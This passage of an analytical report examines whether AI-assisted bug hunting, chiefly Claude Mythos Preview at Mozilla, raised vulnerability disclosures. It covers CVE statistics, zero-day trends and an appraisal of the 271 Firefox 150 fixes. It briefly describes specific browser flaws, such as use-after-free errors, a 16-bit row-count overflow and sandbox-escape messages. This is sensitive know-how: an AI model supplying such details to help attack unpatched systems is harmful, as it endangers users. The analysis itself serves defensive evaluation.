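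*China's disclosure rules.* Since September 2021, companies in China have had to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days. They may not share details with most foreign organisations. Duo, a security company, quotes researchers who say the rules create a "near total collection" of the flaws found in the country. The rules could also affect reports of flaws in American products, because Chinese researchers search those too. SC Magazine described an early count of their reports to five American software makers, which found little change overall but a drop from 59 to 11 in one month at Microsoft.

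Strict rules do not bias the comparison if they stay the same, because they affect both periods equally, but a tightening in spring 2026 would bias it. Mosk looked for signs of one and found none. Flaws that Chinese companies published themselves rose from 46 to 62 a month, and the share published through independent organisations such as VulDB stayed at about 60%. VulDB's output for Chinese products did fall from 172 in April to 18 in July before recovering, which probably inflated the estimates for those months. Public data can't reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database, but the authorities would have had to hold back about 430 a month to explain the whole difference in growth, more than twice as many as became public.

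### Epoch AI's count for 21 organisations

Epoch AI (2026) counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 large issuers, including Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Adobe, Linux and Mozilla. Before the Mythos announcement, their highest monthly total was about 490. They published about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July, and the July total was roughly five times the old record. An earlier edition, *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (Epoch AI, 2026), put the old record at about 440. The figure changed because issuers revise severity ratings after publication.

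This is a before-and-after count without a comparison group, and Epoch AI acknowledges that greater interest in finding bugs may explain part of the rise. The list also includes companies both with and without early access. Mosk counts Oracle and Adobe among those without it. Changes in how an issuer assigns CVEs can also affect the count. Linux began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and soon assigned them to thousands of routine fixes.

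Epoch AI's dataset allows a rough comparison because it includes totals for every issuer. All issuers together published 2,035 high or critical CVEs in January 2026 and 5,422 in July. If the 21 companies published at most 490 in January, their monthly count grew at least fivefold by July, while the count for everyone else grew at most 1.9-fold. The growth factor for the 21 was therefore at least 2.7 times that of the rest. In Mosk's version with plain counts, the growth factor for the 13 companies was 3.1 times that of the Chinese companies. The two results are similar even though they cover different companies, dates and severity levels.

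The same dataset shows that the Chinese companies were unusual. In Epoch's totals, disclosures outside the 13 companies nearly doubled, from about 4,200 CVEs a month in the six months before the launch to 8,000 in the six months after, while those for Chinese products rose 23%. With everyone outside the 13 as the comparison, the simple calculation gives about 59 extra flaws per company per month instead of 80. For the effect of Mythos, 59 is probably too low, because some of these other companies joined Glasswing in June and many used other AI. The estimate of 80 is probably too high, because it includes whatever else raised disclosures outside China.

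### Would attackers have found the flaws first?

Finding a flaw early does the most good if an attacker would otherwise have found it soon. Mosk used two public catalogues to check whether attackers had exploited each flaw. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 companies' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese companies. The share of flaws that attackers were already using when the company disclosed them (zero-days) fell by about 70%.

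The exploited share can fall even if AI isn't finding flaws before attackers do. Suppose a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers use 2 of them. It then discloses another 100 that a model found, and attackers use none of those. The exploited share falls from 2% to 1%, although attackers have still used only 2 flaws. Flaws found by scanning code will also tend to include few zero-days, because companies often learn of a zero-day only by detecting an attack.

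If AI had found some flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days should have fallen. Mosk compared that number with the figure for the 26 large non-Chinese companies, up to May 2026. The estimated change is a 29% fall, with a 95% range from a 73% fall to an 84% rise. The data are compatible with AI having prevented half of the zero-days or none.

The comparison with Chinese companies is weak for a different reason. Evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw in a Chinese company's product typically appears 175 days after disclosure, compared with the same day for the 13 companies. Only eight of the Chinese companies' flaws in the main window had evidence of exploitation within three months.

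A widely used scoring system predicted that attackers were as likely to exploit the extra flaws as earlier ones, and the number with public attack code rose by about two thirds. Attackers may have had more flaws to choose from than they could use. ITPro reports that Google's threat researchers counted 18 exploited flaws a month across all vendors from January to August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from 8 to 11. If the 18 include the 11, most of the increase came from flaws that attackers began using after disclosure. Faster discovery prevents those attacks only if users also install the fixes quickly, and Mosk has no data on when users install them.

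Six months is also a short time for such a test. Before the launch, attackers had probably already prepared most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026. At the rediscovery rates from the RAND study, other people would have found and published only about 3% to 7% of the extra flaws within six months. The 13 companies have about four zero-days a month. If AI cut that to two, detecting the change reliably would take about ten months of data, even with a perfectly steady comparison group.

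## A worked appraisal: the 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150

On 21 April 2026, Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's (2026) advisory for the release originally listed 41 CVEs. Mozilla owns the code, ran the model, runs its own fuzzers and receives outside reports, so it holds nearly all the records an assessor would want, and it has published an unusual number of them.

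### What the 271 contains

Of the 41 CVEs, 38 each describe one flaw that somebody outside Mozilla reported. The other three are "roll-ups", which Mozilla uses to group bugs that its own staff and tools found. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the roll-ups hold 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. The 271 are among these 316. Fuzzing, manual inspection and other models account for the remaining 45. (Mozilla later added two more CVEs to the advisory, both for finds by its fuzzing team.)

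The advisory's credits don't show Claude's contribution to the 271 vulnerabilities. Three CVEs credit Anthropic researchers "using Claude", but those flaws came from an earlier search and are not among the 271. The roll-ups credit Mozilla engineers and the fuzzing team, without mentioning any model.

The 271 bugs were all fixed, so the count is much more reliable than a count of candidate findings. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A low rating means that the bug, such as a safe crash, is far from causing harm, so about 260 is a better count of vulnerabilities in the strict sense. Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs with dangerous symptoms, such as a memory error that AddressSanitizer reports. It presumes that somebody could exploit them with enough effort, even if nobody has built an attack. An attacker would also need to combine most of these high-rated bugs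 with other flaws, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a restricted process that limits what hijacked code can do.

Mozilla hasn't published a breakdown by type. In the roll-ups' titles, it calls the contents memory safety bugs, but in the descriptions it says that only some of them showed evidence of memory corruption. At least one public Mozilla bug report concerns misplaced trust between two parts of the browser and involves no memory error of its own.

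It is also unclear how many of the 271 vulnerabilities the older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found or could have found. Mozilla credits all of them to Mythos Preview. Its rough breakdown of all the security fixes it shipped in April does include a separate group for other models.

| Origin of the fixes shipped in April 2026 | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
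| Other models in the same scaffold | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Outside reporters | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

The three middle rows are approximate because Mozilla says only that 111 bugs split roughly into thirds.

### How Mozilla searched

Mozilla's engineers had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and report flaws, but the false alarms made this impractical. After fixing the bugs that Anthropic sent in February 2026, they built a scaffold on top of Mozilla's existing fuzzing system. The scaffold let the model write a test, run it and see whether Firefox failed. They began with Opus 4.6, watching each run in a terminal and adjusting the prompts. They then spread the work over many temporary virtual machines, each searching one file.

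The basic instruction stayed simple, telling the model that a particular piece of code contained a bug and asking it to find the bug and build a test. Staff judgement and automated signals determined which files and functions to search. For sandbox escapes, in which a hijacked website process takes over the main browser, the model could also rewrite the Firefox code that runs inside the sandbox. This gave the model the powers of an attacker who had already hijacked that process.

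Mozilla's *IndexedDB heap use-after-free in [@ FileInfo::UpdateReferences]* shows the scaffold's output for one flaw in browser storage. Mozilla fixed the flaw before Firefox 150, so it isn't one of the 271. The report includes the cause, a crash log, a test, a suggested fix and a "verifier verdict" that approved the finding and listed no concerns. Engineers then assessed the risk, reviewed a patch and prepared it for older versions of Firefox. Across the whole effort, more than 100 people contributed code.

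Mozilla attributes the improvement to more capable models and much better techniques for using them. It says a better model improves every stage, from spotting a bug to writing the test and explaining the danger. This account is plausible because it comes from engineers who watched the improvement happen, but Mozilla doesn't estimate how much each factor contributed. Its staff also read logs of failed attempts and saw the model repeatedly try an escape route that an earlier design change had closed. The records needed to calculate a success rate therefore probably exist, but Mozilla hasn't published the number of runs, the false alarms or the cost.

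### The earlier search with Opus 4.6

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own search of Firefox with Opus 4.6, which produced 112 reports, of which 22 were vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview's 271 vulnerabilities are about 12 times as many, and its 180 high-severity bugs are about 13 times the 14 that Opus found. But the two searches differed in much more than the model.

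| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Scaffold | Anthropic's, with automatic checks | Mozilla's, built on its fuzzing system |
| Where it looked | Nearly 6,000 C++ files, starting with the JavaScript engine | Files and functions that staff and automated signals picked |
| Length of search | Two weeks | Not published |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |

Most of these differences probably favoured Mythos Preview. Mozilla's engineers know which parts of Firefox are fragile, and by then they had tuned their scaffold with Opus. Anthropic's team had to learn during its search which crashes Mozilla considered relevant to security. Opus had already removed some of the easier bugs, which worked against Mythos Preview, but 22 bugs are too few to matter much.

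The April breakdown allows a comparison between models within one scaffold. Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 of the fixes and all other models together for about 37, a ratio of about eight to one. This comparison isn't fair either, because Mozilla doesn't say how many runs each model got. If its engineers switched most of their machines to Mythos Preview as soon as they had it, the ratio would mainly reflect that decision.

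Mozilla could settle the question fairly easily. It describes swapping models in its scaffold as trivial, so it could run Opus 4.6 on the Firefox 149 code, with the same files and budget that Mythos Preview had, and count how many of the 271 vulnerabilities it finds. Repeating the run with both models in a plain scaffold would give the four counts needed to separate the model's contribution from that of Mozilla's engineering.

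### Firefox's fixes in earlier months

Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month throughout 2025, 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Its AI scaffold accounts for about 345 of the April fixes. The other 78 or so came from fuzzing, other internal methods and outside reporters, and are roughly three times the 2025 monthly total. The scaffold evidently found bugs beyond those the other methods would have reported that month. Something else also raised the count, and outsiders using AI are an obvious candidate.

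April's total shouldn't be read as a new monthly rate. Many of the bugs were years old, so the model was finding bugs that had accumulated over decades. Fixes can also come weeks after discovery.

The baseline also has to use the same unit as the claim. In Anthropic's chart, the 22 vulnerabilities from Opus 4.6 exceed the total for any month of 2025, but Mozilla's chart shows 20 to 30 fixes in those months. For February 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI uncovers over 100 security vulnerabilities in Firefox* counts 52 CVEs, again lower than Mozilla's 60 to 70. The totals probably differ because Anthropic counted each roll-up as one vulnerability and Mozilla counted every bug inside it. Comparing the 271 with Anthropic's chart would therefore exaggerate the increase.

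The same problem affects a comparison by severity. Ben Asher and colleagues describe their 14 high-severity finds as almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities Mozilla fixed in 2025, which implies a total of slightly over 70. At that rate, Mythos Preview's 180 high-severity finds would be about two and a half years' worth of fixes, or less if the 2025 figure counts each roll-up as a single vulnerability.

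Mozilla has not published a breakdown by finder for 2025, and one can't be worked out from the advisories because they credit staff and the fuzzing team jointly for each roll-up. The advisories do identify 35 flaws in Firefox 150 that came from neither Mozilla nor Anthropic. Mozilla rated only 8 of these (23%) high, compared with 66% of the 271. Eleven of the 35 involved bypassed protections, spoofing or gains in privilege. The outsiders seem to have been looking for different kinds of bug, which makes it less likely that they would soon have found most of the 271.

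### Twelve reports that Mozilla opened

Mozilla normally keeps bug reports private for months after a fix. In May 2026 it opened twelve reports early, covering different parts of the browser, and called the selection somewhat arbitrary. It doesn't name the model that found any of these bugs. Mozilla tagged one, number 2022034, as fixed in Firefox 149, so that bug is apparently not among the 271.

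The table is based mainly on Mozilla's short descriptions. Its third column is a judgement about what a fuzzer would have needed.

| Report | What goes wrong | What a fuzzer would have needed | Evidence about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024918 | The compiler leaves a WebAssembly object unfilled | A program that passes one object through several others | A reviewer approved the mistake a year earlier |
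| 2024437 | A 15-year-old flaw in the "legend" element | A page that combines several rare conditions | None published |
| 2021894 | Badly timed messages corrupt a count in browser storage | A hijacked website process and exact timing | None published |
| 2022034 | The main process mistakes a number for a pointer | A hijacked process and one special value | Contestants had attacked similar messages |
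| 2024653 | A page deletes an "object" element that is still in use | Nested elements and a repeated setting | The safeguard exists in neighbouring code |
| 2022733 | Firefox frees connection data while copying a list | A hijacked process and thousands of entries | None published |
| 2023958 | Firefox reads past the end of a DNS reply | A simulated malicious DNS server | None published |
| 2025977 | A 20-year-old flaw in XSLT, a language for transforming documents | A document with nested lookups | A Google researcher had found another XSLT flaw |
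| 2027298 | The colour picker disappears while still in use | A simulated choice by the user | None published |
| 2023817 | The main process decodes an image from an untrusted one | A rule about trust, since nothing crashes | It takes the reasoning that auditors do |
| 2029813 | Data slips past the checks around a sandboxed library | A hijacked library | None published |
| 2026305 | A table with over 65,535 rows overflows a field | A very long table | Engineers had discussed the size limit |

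An ordinary web page or program triggers five of the twelve (2024918, 2024437, 2024653, 2025977 and 2026305), so a standard browser fuzzer could in principle have produced the inputs. Six more need a special set-up, such as a hijacked process. The twelfth, 2023817, involves a wallpaper image that would not crash anything unless the image decoder had its own flaw. Even if Mozilla had drawn the twelve at random, the share of the 271 that a standard fuzzer could trigger could be from 15% to 72%.

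**The WebAssembly bug (2024918).** Firefox's compiler can skip creating an object if nothing outside the current piece of code will use it. Mozilla's *Escape analysis bypass via phi in [@ IsWasmStructEscaped] leaves uninitialized anyref* explains that one comparison used the wrong variable, so the compiler missed an outside use and left the object's memory unfilled. An attacker could fill that memory in advance. Mozilla records that an engineer introduced the mistake while tidying up the code for Firefox 137, and a colleague approved the change. Test builds of Firefox contain a check that would have caught the error, so a fuzzer only had to generate a program that triggered it. Mozilla says fuzzers inside and outside the company had tested this code extensively.

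A year of unsuccessful fuzzing is weak evidence that a bug would stay undiscovered, though. A bug with a constant discovery rate of three a year would still have a 5% chance of surviving the first year, and then a 95% chance of being found in the second. Running a JavaScript fuzzer such as Fuzzilli on the old code would be a better test.

**The XSLT bug (2025977).** This bug survived for 20 years, though people probably didn't search steadily throughout. If they had, the same reasoning would limit the chance of discovery in the next year to about 14%. The flaw involves XSLT's key function, and Mozilla's *Crash [@ xul.dll!nsDependentCSubstring::nsDependentCSubstring]* contains a comment from a fuzzer's author, who had to stop testing that function because another bug crashed Firefox so quickly. The other bug stayed open for about six years, and the record doesn't show whether the author resumed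 testing. If those six years are excluded, leaving 14 years of effective searching, the limit rises to about 19%. People were also looking at XSLT more recently. According to Mozilla, Ivan Fratric of Google Project Zero reported a different XSLT flaw in 2025.

**The table bug (2026305).** A web page can make a table cell stretch to the bottom of its table, which bypasses the usual limit on how many rows a cell may cover. Once the table has more than 65,535 rows, the cell's row count no longer fits in its 16-bit field. Fourteen years earlier, Mozilla engineers had discussed raising an older limit to about that number. They knew the field was small but didn't mention this overflow. As with the FFmpeg slices, a fuzzer set to try very large counts might have found the bug quickly.

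**The message bug (2022034).** Mozilla's *[meta] Type checking for JS IPC messages* notes that contestants at Pwn2Own had twice escaped the sandbox by sending JavaScript values between Firefox's processes. Skilled people were already attacking this part of the browser, so human rediscovery seems more likely for this bug than for most of the others.

**The "object" bug (2024653).** When a page changes an attribute of an "object" element, Firefox delays scripts until it is safe to run them. It didn't do this if the page set the attribute to the value it already had, so a script could delete an element that Firefox was still using. Mozilla's *Heap use-after-free in [@ nsObjectLoadingContent::UnloadObject] via missing script blocker on same-value setAttribute* shows the two cases a few lines apart, so an auditor who compared them might have noticed the missing delay. The bug also affected Firefox's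 2023 long-term release.

Both of the Firefox 150 reports described in detail here have duplicates. Mozilla numbers reports in the order it receives them, so the duplicate of the WebAssembly bug (2027986) came after the report that Mozilla published, but the duplicate of the "object" bug (2024435) came before its published report. If both duplicates came from Mozilla's scaffold, they aren't evidence that anyone else found the bugs. If an outsider or a fuzzer filed them, another finder found one bug soon after the AI did and the other before the AI did. Mozilla could settle this by saying who filed the duplicates.

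### "Could have" and "would have"

Mozilla's statement that an elite human researcher could have found every one of these bugs comes from Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer. His team has years of experience with the work of such researchers, so the statement is good evidence that Mythos Preview wasn't finding flaws beyond human understanding. But it means only that a good researcher who studied the right code for long enough might have found each bug, not that one would have chosen that code in time to find it by April 2027.

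Suppose an elite researcher who studied the right file would have a 90% chance of spotting each of the 271 bugs, but each file has only a 5% chance of being studied this way within a year. Researchers would then find about 12 of the bugs that year, even though all 271 were within human ability.

Holley writes that attackers may spend many months on a single bug. If the average were three months, 271 bugs would take one person 68 years. Many would surely have been quicker. Reading a clear explanation of a bug also makes it easy to overestimate how findable the bug was. Mozilla could test Holley's claim by giving researchers the old files, mixed with files that have no known flaw, and recording what they find in a fixed time.

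The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* interprets Holley as saying that no human team could have found 271 bugs so fast. He didn't write that, and Mozilla hasn't said how long the search took, nor has it tried the same search with people. The 2025 record supports a narrower claim, that at that year's rate of 20 to 30 fixes a month, everyone then searching Firefox would have needed 9 to 14 months to produce 271 fixes of any kind.

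At that pace of 30 fixes a month, people would have found at most 90 of the 271 bugs in three months, even if they had found no other bugs, leaving at least 181. This limit assumes that people find bugs at the same rate as they are fixed. It also doesn't describe a world entirely without AI, since some outsiders may have used models in 2025.

The limit is much weaker when based on the search effort of April 2026. Fuzzers, staff and outsiders produced about 78 fixes that month without Mozilla's AI scaffold, so at that rate they could have found up to 234 of the 271 in three months. The true number would probably have been far lower, because there were many other bugs to find. Rival laboratories were also searching. Firefox 150.0.3, released three weeks after Firefox 150, fixed a serious WebAssembly flaw that Mozilla (2026) credits to OpenAI's Preparedness team and the researcher Bill Demirkapi.

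Mozilla's figures set no useful limit for either baseline beyond three months. Older studies of Chrome found yearly discovery rates of 10% to 58%, which would leave between 114 and 244 of the 271 bugs unfound after a year, but those rates are for a different browser and predate language models.

| Baseline | Evidence | AI's contribution to the 271 | Record that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
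| The search effort of 2025, as a stand-in for no AI | 20 to 30 fixes a month from all sources | 181 to 271 still unfound after three months | Monthly discoveries by finder, including any use of AI |
| The effort of April 2026 without Mozilla's AI scaffold | About 78 fixes that month | 37 to 271 still unfound after three months | Who filed each duplicate, and when |
| Opus 4.6 in Mozilla's scaffold | About 37 April fixes from all other models, with unknown budgets | Cannot be estimated | An Opus run on the same code with the same budget |
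| Mythos Preview in a plain scaffold | Mozilla credits both the model and its own techniques | Cannot be estimated | A run on the same files in a plain scaffold |
| More fuzzing | A standard fuzzer could have triggered 5 of the 12 opened bugs | Cannot be estimated | Repeated fuzzing of the old code, and the overlap between fuzzers and the scaffold |
| The same money spent on researchers | No published costs | Cannot be estimated | Model fees, computing costs and staff hours |
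| Other teams with similar AI | OpenAI's find, fixed three weeks later | Cannot be estimated | Other laboratories' unpublished Firefox findings, with dates |
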